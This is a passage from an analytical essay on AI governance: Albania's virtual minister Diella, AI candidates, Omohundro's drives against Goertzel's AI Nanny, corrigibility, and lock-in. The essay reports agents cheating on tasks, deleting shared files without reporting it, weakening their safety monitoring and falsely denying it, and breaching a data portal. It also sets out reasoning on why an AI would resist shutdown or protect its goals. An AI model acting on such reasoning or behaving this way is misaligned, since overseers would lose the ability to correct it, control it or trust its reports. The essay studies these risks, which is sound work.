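The court's full reasoning, published on 9 November, gave Diella much less status than Rama had given it. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court considered Diella a data-processing tool, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court added that the rules on who may become a minister and which other posts a minister may hold therefore did not apply to Diella. The decrees survived partly for this reason.

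Two judges disagreed, arguing that the court should have ruled on the substance of the case because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image.

The majority's comments on AI may matter more than the result. The court held that using a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who legally holds the power remains responsible for what the AI does, so the firm that lost a tender would have someone to sue. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further requirements, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against biased algorithms, and the ability to suspend the system if someone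 may have tampered with its data. Under these principles, a government could use an AI adviser but could not simply hand a minister's powers to it.

### Gjoni and the manual checks

On 17 November 2026, Rama announced that a second system, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in public procurement, according to Kokonozi's report for the public broadcaster, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). This was part of a plan to have one central body buy goods and services for many state institutions. Diella presented the plan in a video message, 24 Orë reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

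Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a more modest role for AI than awarding every tender. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms did not have to collect the same papers for every bid. Gjoni would focus on various procurement processes that Rama did not specify. In an undated statement in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, probably that of 2027.

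Rama also changed the promise, saying that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it manually, according to the Albanian news site Albeu. He expected that losing bidders would at first want to go through every page, and he hoped they would eventually accept that they had deserved to lose.

This improves on asking people to trust that a machine is incorruptible. Losing bidders are likely to check more carefully than the Polish officials who questioned less than 1 per cent of an AI's recommendations, because a firm that finds an error may win a contract. But bidders would need to see the scores, the criteria and who wrote them, and feel safe enough to complain. If the prosecutors are right about the kidnapped entrepreneur, the weak point in Albania's system was the safety of bidders rather than their ability to notice that something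 was wrong.

### Other AI politicians

Most other AI politicians have had a title or a candidacy but no power. In September 2025 Japan's Path to Rebirth, a small party that had won no seats in two elections that summer, announced that an AI would lead it. Its founder had resigned, and Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who studies AI, won the contest to replace him and became the AI's human assistant. Okumura said the AI would not direct members' political activities but would make decisions such as how to distribute the party's resources. Okumura, who would otherwise have led the party himself, set up the AI and explained its decisions.

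Voters have shown little interest in AI candidates. "AI Steve", a chatbot version of the businessman Steve Endacott, stood for the British parliament in Brighton in 2024 and received 179 votes. If elected, Endacott would have taken the seat and voted as the system and its users advised. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received 327 of about 11,000 votes. OpenAI, whose technology VIC used, had already taken action against it because its rules did not allow political campaigning. A mayor who depended on VIC could have lost the system that made the city's decisions because a supplier enforced its terms of service.

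These cases show that humans can keep control even when a machine holds the title, and Albania's case shows that the public may find it hard to learn who exercises that control. They do not show whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence, which might be able to resist its operators. They also do not test whether an AI governs well, because there is no public evidence that Diella has ever decided a tender, and no AI candidate has taken office.

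The checks that worked in Albania also came from outside the system. Special prosecutors investigated AKSHI, judges ruled on Diella's status, and journalists discovered that its specifications were barely finished. The European Union gave the government a reason to take corruption seriously, and one of the accused businessmen was detained in France. If a single AI authority governed every country, investigators would depend on the system they were investigating.

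## Would the system keep to its mandate, and could a mistake be undone?

Even if nobody misused the central AI, it could go wrong by following its instructions too literally. Alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the intended goals, is already hard for a chatbot. When a chatbot fails, its developer can withdraw it and users can switch to a competitor, but people governed by a central AI would have no competitor to switch to.

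Suppose a world authority has 100 units of money to spend on ten things, including protecting groundwater. A planner who valued all ten equally would give each 10 units. If the AI's formula leaves out groundwater, the AI will give the other nine about 11 units each and groundwater nothing. The result could be a famine, even though the formula covers nine of the ten things. A clumsy government with the same formula might do less harm, because some of its officials would ignore the plan.

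A world authority would make this mistake everywhere at once, so people whose wells had run dry could not compare themselves with neighbours who had avoided it. The authority's reports might show steady progress until the harvests failed, because they would cover only the nine things in the formula.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The missing goal would matter less if the AI let people add it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that it would. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a harmless goal, such as playing good chess, can lead to harmful behaviour:

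1. A goal-seeking system chooses the actions that it expects to achieve its goal.
2. A chess robot wins no games after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
3. It would win less chess if someone changed its goal to include draughts, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
4. More computers and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

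The robot doesn't need fear or ambition to do any of this. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He allows that a system whose goal is to turn itself off would not resist being turned off, and that a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse. For example, a defeated military system might agree to changes that preserved some of its goals if its enemies would otherwise destroy it. But a system would have reason to accept such a deal only if someone were strong enough to threaten it, and nobody could threaten an all-powerful ruler.

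The argument shows that an AI would have a reason to resist being turned off, but not that it always would. Suppose an AI would score 100 points on its formula if it kept running and none if people turned it off, with a 10 per cent chance that they will. By that formula, resisting is worthwhile only if the attempt itself loses fewer than 10 points. A system in a locked data centre might lose too many points by resisting, or be too likely to fail, but one that already ran the power stations might lose almost none.

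### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel admired Omohundro's paper but thought its arguments were "mainly evolutionary". In his view, they apply to an AI competing for survival with systems about as powerful as itself. His AI Nanny, the temporary guardian with worldwide surveillance and robots, would have no such competitors, and one of its goals would be to prevent any from emerging for 200 years. Goertzel also thought that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to become greedy and replace them.

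He is right that a system without rivals can avoid an arms race, so it might need far fewer resources. But the chess robot's reasoning doesn't depend on competition. A 10 per cent chance of being turned off is enough, and people much weaker than the robot can create that chance. Omohundro (2016) states in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the drives are not restricted to evolved systems.

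In a separate argument about why systems become more rational, Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that competition in evolution and markets removes only the weaknesses that competitors can currently exploit, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would look for every possible weakness. Goertzel has a fair answer, which is that the Nanny would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. But that inhibition would not give it a reason to let people turn it off.

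Goertzel's point about greed also supports Omohundro's argument more than his own. Both expect an AI to keep the goals it starts with. Goertzel finds this reassuring because the Nanny would not turn into a tyrant, but it also means a Nanny with a faulty formula would keep the fault. The Nanny would also have to stop anyone else from building a powerful AI in order to remain without rivals. Goertzel's design therefore deliberately includes some of the power-seeking that he thought would not arise by itself.

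The weakest part of Omohundro's argument is its assumption that an AI consistently pursues one goal in the outside world. A language model that answers a question about tax and keeps no memory of the conversation may have no lasting goal to protect. The assumption fits a central AI better, since its job would be to carry out policies over decades.

### Is a nanny easier to make safe?

Goertzel also has to answer Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would need most of what a fully friendly superintelligence needs. He found it wholly implausible that the Nanny could be the harder of the two to build, partly because its makers would not be trying to predict something vastly more intelligent than themselves. The two projects share some problems but not others:

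| Problem | AI Nanny | Self-improving friendly superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stating goals without dangerous gaps | Yes | Yes |
| Getting the AI to adopt those goals as intended | Yes | Yes |
| Making sure it accepts correction if the goals are wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Preserving its goals through repeated redesign | Mostly avoided | Yes |
| Predicting a vastly more intelligent system | Partly avoided | Yes |
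| Transferring world power safely to a successor | Yes | Perhaps not |

Goertzel is probably right that the Nanny would be easier. But his plan works only if people can build it safely well before they know how to build the other system, and developers have not solved the problems in the first three rows even for today's models. The Nanny would also eventually have to hand over to a more intelligent AI, so building it would only postpone the harder problems. The objection therefore seriously weakens the case for the full Nanny, but it is a smaller problem for the simpler versions that would only enforce a ban.

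Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret even its goal of listening to people's corrections. He said that people should learn how such a system behaves before giving it too much power.

### How well today's models follow instructions

People can begin to get that feel from AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the researchers ran each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and achieving the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team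 was still using, and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent, were at the other extreme. Even at the lowest of these rates, an authority that made a million decisions a day would cheat 8,000 times. The real number could be much smaller, because many decisions offer no opportunity to cheat, but a single instance could do great damage.

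Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating.

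The measured rate also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate of any model tested, and the next lowest was 39 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes help.

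Asking a model whether it has cheated is less useful. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. A parliament that questioned its AI ruler would have the same difficulty telling a misunderstanding from a lie.

Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside such tests. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In June, one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) described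 two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Claude models that took unauthorised actions against outside systems during evaluations, and reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest training.

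The safety laboratory Apollo Research found behaviour closer to what Omohundro predicted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developers, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is some evidence against Goertzel's reply, since the model appeared to protect its goals without having to fight a rival for survival, though occasional reasoning like this does not amount to a plan to stay in power.

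Even Omohundro's example has a real counterpart. TIME reported in February 2025 that when researchers asked several models to beat a much stronger chess program, two of them sometimes tampered with the game instead. Their attempts to win by forbidden means fit part of his argument, but the experiment did not test whether they would resist being turned off.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important work. That is reasonable, because a system that ignores a limit on deleting files may also ignore a limit on spending. Today's tests can therefore reveal faults that would disqualify a system from ruling, but a perfect score would not show that it was fit to rule. An agent that never cheats in 1,000 small tasks may behave differently when it has more power or faces a new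 situation, and no test can give it real control of the world to see what it does.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI would let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down, even if its current goals gave it a reason to resist. Many other mistakes would then be less serious, since people could, for example, fix the groundwater formula after the first wells ran dry. Rost notes that researchers do not yet know whether they can make a system corrigible if it is capable of resisting.

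The obvious way to let people shut the AI down is to give shutdown a score in its formula, but the right score is hard to choose. If shutdown scores less than continuing to run, the AI has a reason to prevent it. If it scores more, the AI has a reason to cause it, perhaps by alarming people until they press the button. If the scores are equal, the AI has no reason to do either, but also no reason to keep the button working. It might, for example, cut off the button's power supply while redesigning an electricity grid.

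*The shutdown problem* shows mathematically that agents meeting some conditions that seem reasonable will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. Suppose two AIs each expect to gain 1 point a year for as long as they run. The impatient one values each year's point half as much as the previous year's, so its whole future is worth 2 points. The patient one values each year's point at 99 per cent of the previous year's, so its future is worth 100. If each faced a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the impatient AI would give up at most 0.2 points to remove that risk, and the patient one up to 10.

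This is awkward for supporters of a central AI, who want a ruler that cares more about the distant future than voters do. That concern for the future would also give the AI a stronger reason to stay in office, unless its designers found a way to avoid the problem.

People would also need to be able to use their power to correct the AI. Rost argues that using an override must not require abilities that the people in charge of it lack. A parliament could never stop the AI if it first had to find an error in reasoning that no human could follow. A rule that let parliament halt the AI by a vote, without having to prove anything, would be easier to use but would also allow more mistaken halts.

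### Thirty-five seconds and several days

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop any of its computing jobs from producing model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access. It could accept the pause because this mainly delayed its own research. If those models had been running the world's hospitals and food supply, OpenAI might still have been able to stop them within 35 seconds, but going 11 days without them could have killed a great many people.

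Recovering from a software fault can take much longer than stopping it, even in systems far simpler than a global brain. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. Delta still had staff who knew how to run an airline, and recovering from a mistake by a global AI government could be harder if few people still knew how to govern without it.

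A central AI would gradually remove that advantage. If 5 per cent of the officials who could run an electricity grid without it left each year, and nobody replaced them, only 36 per cent would remain after 20 years. After Goertzel's 200 years, nobody alive would have governed a country. If the AI had decided millions of property disputes, people who turned it off would also have to settle who owned each house, perhaps by rules that only the AI had applied.

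An AI could therefore be perfectly corrigible and still be almost impossible to turn off. Suppose that turning it off would cost 1 per cent of a year's world output at first, but 30 per cent after 20 years of growing dependence. A parliament would by then have reason to tolerate any fault that it expected to cost less than 30 per cent. The AI would not have to resist, deceive anyone or even notice that the parliament was considering a shutdown.

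### How a world government could last indefinitely

Lock-in is harder to undo than dependence, because it entrenches values or institutions so deeply that later generations practically cannot change them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, if the major powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

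According to the argument, governments usually change because rulers die and their successors often have other ideas. The Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and within six years his reforms had helped to end the system that chose him. An AI would not age, and engineers could copy its goals exactly onto new machines, using extra copies to guard against errors. If each of three copies of a digit independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, the majority would be wrong only about three times in a million. With five copies, it would be wrong about once in 100 million.

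Governments also fall because soldiers or officials stop obeying them, or because another state defeats or outperforms them. A world AI with its own robots and surveillance would need few human helpers and would have no rival state. It could last a very long time without being invulnerable. If a government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of falling within about 34 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, that period would be almost 7,000 years.

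The argument assumes that the AI's behaviour would be as stable as its stored goals. Copying a rule perfectly does not settle how it applies to something new. A law that protects every person, for example, would need interpretation if people created conscious digital minds. A disaster or design fault could also destroy a system that had seemed secure. Lock-in may therefore not last for millions of years, but even a few centuries of it would affect everyone now alive and their grandchildren.

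Some permanent rules, such as a ban on slavery, might be good, but people are poor judges of which of their values should be permanent. If the great powers had locked in a world government in 1900, it would probably have preserved their colonies and denied women the vote in almost every country. Forethought adds that rapid progress in AI could force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years, leaving little time to learn from mistakes. Building a Nanny that prevented superintelligence forever, an option Goertzel allowed for in his later paper, would be one such decision.

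### Expiry dates, narrow powers and rivals

An expiry date is the simplest protection. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of failing during a five-year term would be about 5 per cent, compared with 87 per cent over 200 years. An expiry date also helps because letting an arrangement lapse is easier than changing it. The founders of the United Nations gave five countries a veto in 1945, with no end date. All five have to agree to any change in the Charter, and they still have the veto 81 years later.

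But 40 renewals of a five-year term would bring the risk back to 87 per cent, so an expiry date helps only if people might really refuse to renew the term. To refuse, they would need institutions that could take over on the day it ended. The AI would also have to give up its powers, and the treaty's expiry date would not make it do so if it was not corrigible.

Limiting the AI's scope would reduce dependence on it, since a world that used AI only to set a carbon price could go back to setting the price itself. But a narrow goal is not enough. Omohundro's robot only plays chess, yet it has a reason to acquire money and computers, so the limits have to apply to what the system can do as well as to its purpose. An AI that calculates a carbon price but has no access to bank accounts cannot collect the charge. The AI's mandate could still grow if people kept voting to extend it.

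Rival AI systems could correct each other's mistakes, a check that a single ruling system would lack. They would do this less reliably if they made the same mistakes, as today's models often do. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

Goertzel's reply to Omohundro is a problem for this remedy, because if the dangerous drives come from competition, adding rivals would help create them. But if Omohundro is right, even a single AI would have these drives, and nobody would be there to hold it back. Omohundro wants developers to give AI systems cooperative goals, and societies to back this up with laws and enforcement, much as they do for people. GLM-5.3's behaviour supports Omohundro slightly more, so rivals seem the better choice, provided they are different enough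 to catch each other's errors and none can defeat the rest.

A cautious plan would combine the remedies, because they protect against different failures. Narrow powers limit the damage an AI can do in a year, and an expiry date limits how long it can continue. Rival systems make a failure easier to notice and could take over some of the work if people turned one system off.

### Before a permanent handover

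The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that people should not build such machines unless someone can show them to be "reliably stable and obedient". A good record alone could not meet this standard. The earlier limit for a 200-year term was a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,900. To be 95 per cent confident from experience that an AI met that limit, people would need to observe about 5,700 years without a failure. Testing 5,700 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies would share the same flaws and none of them would be ruling the world.

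Researchers would therefore also have to understand how the system worked well enough to predict its behavior in new situations. One team could plant faulty goals in test versions, and another could try to find and remove them. Governments could repeat this test with more capable systems to check whether they were harder to correct. Governments would also have to show that people could manage without the AI, for example by running a country's power, payments and courts for a month with the system off. This exercise would be expensive, but if it were too dangerous to attempt, the country would already have lost most of its ability to reverse its decision to adopt the system.

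Bess doubts that humanity will wait for such proof, because the machines would give their makers immense power. Waiting could also be dangerous. At the earlier example's 9.5 per cent yearly risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within ten years. But even that risk would justify a permanent handover only if a reversible one could not give similar protection.

A supporter might argue against giving the AI an off switch, because an attacker who seized it could disable the AI and then build the weapon the AI was there to prevent. This is the best reason for making the AI's power irrevocable. But several countries could share control of the switch, so that an attacker would have to seize control from more than one of them. These countries might sometimes halt a sound AI by mistake, leaving the world less protected until they restarted it.
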